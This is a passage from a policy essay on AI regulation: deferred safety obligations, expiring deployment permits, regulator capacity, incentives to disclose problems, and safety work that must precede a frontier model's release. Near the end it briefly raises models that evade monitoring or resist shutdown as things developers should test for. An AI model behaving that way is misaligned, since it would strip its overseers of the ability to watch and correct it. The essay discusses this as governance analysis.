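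Belfield also suggests making access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on following the rules. A regulator could then punish a developer that missed a deadline by delaying its next training run. Customers could keep using the current model, so this threat would be more credible than revocation. But the delay wouldn't address a danger in the current model, and the threat would be weaker if developers learned to train powerful models with far fewer chips.

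Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether US law would allow a system of government approval for training, the release of weights and access to hosted models. They think it probably would, but only if Congress passed a new statute, since agencies lack clear authority over something so important. The First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also advise regulators to state exactly what permission a developer has and when it begins. This matters for deferred obligations because a developer whose licence clearly lasts 60 days has a weaker claim to a hearing when it ends than one that believed its permission was permanent.

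Writing the standards may be harder than passing the law. Reactor engineers broadly agree on how to analyse a loss of cooling water, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI. Most existing AI standards were written for narrower systems, and methods for predicting misuse are immature. The Californian approach suggests how to deal with this. If nobody can yet say what result would show that a safeguard works, a promise to finish it later means as little as the plan for Miller's sludge.

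### Staff, users and disclosure

One objection is that regulators don't have enough skilled people to make these decisions. The EU's AI Office has only a small safety unit, and AI companies can pay experts far more. Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI even if the law is sound.

Simple standards and outside verifiers reduce the regulator's work. Drug companies have paid fees that fund FDA reviewers since 1992, and AI developers could do the same, although critics worry that such fees make an agency too eager to please the industry. With an expiry clause, companies must wait if the regulator falls behind, and the public stays protected. This gives companies a reason to support a larger budget for the regulator, but also a reason to lobby against the clause. Expiry clauses don't remove the shortage of experts, so a regulator with very few should allow only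 a few conditional deployments at a time.

Cutting off a product can also hurt people who rely on it. This is a serious objection to ending permission suddenly after years of use, but a weaker one when the product is new, it has few users and everyone knows the end date. Norvane's 2,000 users would have known from the start that they might have to return to the older model after 60 days. For drugs, a regulator can stop new prescriptions while letting patients who seem to benefit continue. AI developers could similarly give existing customers time to move their work, unless the danger is too serious to wait.

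The hardest objection to answer is that strict terms may discourage disclosure. Anthropic's original safety policy had the same problem. A developer that expects to lose its permission after a bad result may test less or avoid recording its doubts.

Aviation has a partial solution. US pilots who report their own accidental rule-breaking to a confidential system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An AI regulator could likewise promise not to fine a company for a fault it reported promptly, and impose heavy fines for hiding one. Norvane's terms use a milder version of this, since the company can get an extension only by admitting the delay two weeks before the deadline. But the regulator can't promise that a dangerous product will stay on sale, so some incentive to hide bad news will remain. Outside testers reduce that incentive because the company doesn't control what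 they find.

These protections work only if the law specifies which tests a developer must complete. If companies choose for themselves, they can most easily avoid a strict condition by never mentioning the missing test. The objection is therefore strongest against voluntary promises.

### Work that should never be deferred

A company should never put off finding out how much serious harm its product could do. Californian judges have given the clearest legal argument for this. Guideline 15126.4 lets an agency settle the details of a protective measure later, but only if it has already identified the harm. San Diego recently lost a case on this point after trying to remove a 30-foot height limit on buildings in one district, according to CEQA Developments' *High Rise Anxiety* (2025). The city studied the effect on views and neighbourhood character but left noise, air quality, wildlife and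 other effects for the review of each later building. The court held that the city had to study those effects too before it changed the limit.

The developer of a frontier model should finish assessing catastrophic risks before release, as the EU Code already requires. A regulator can approve a drug before its benefit is fully established because patients can choose to take the chance, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack have no such choice.

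Safeguards also have to come first when a mistake is irreversible, for the reason Arrow, Fisher and Henry gave. Their argument covers any safeguard that a developer cannot add once other people have the weights. It also covers security against theft, which Belfield would tighten as models become more capable. Adequate security has to be in place before training begins because, as he points out, developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then somebody could already have stolen it.

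Mark and Scher go further and argue that governments should allow the release of frontier models only when they can assure the public that the models are safe and aligned, meaning they reliably pursue the goals people intend. Governments have usually acted after a disaster. The US created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher think that waiting for a disaster would be too late for an AI system more capable than people. Their conclusion depends on a disputed forecast about how powerful and hard to control such systems will become. It is still reasonable to ask a developer that rejects the forecast to test before release whether its model evades monitoring or resists being shut down, since these tests take far less time than might be lost to a mistake.

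By launch day, a developer must also have a working way to withdraw its product. Gans's case for launching in order to learn depends on being able to stop, so it does not support a launch by a developer that has not yet built its monitoring or has never tried its off switch.
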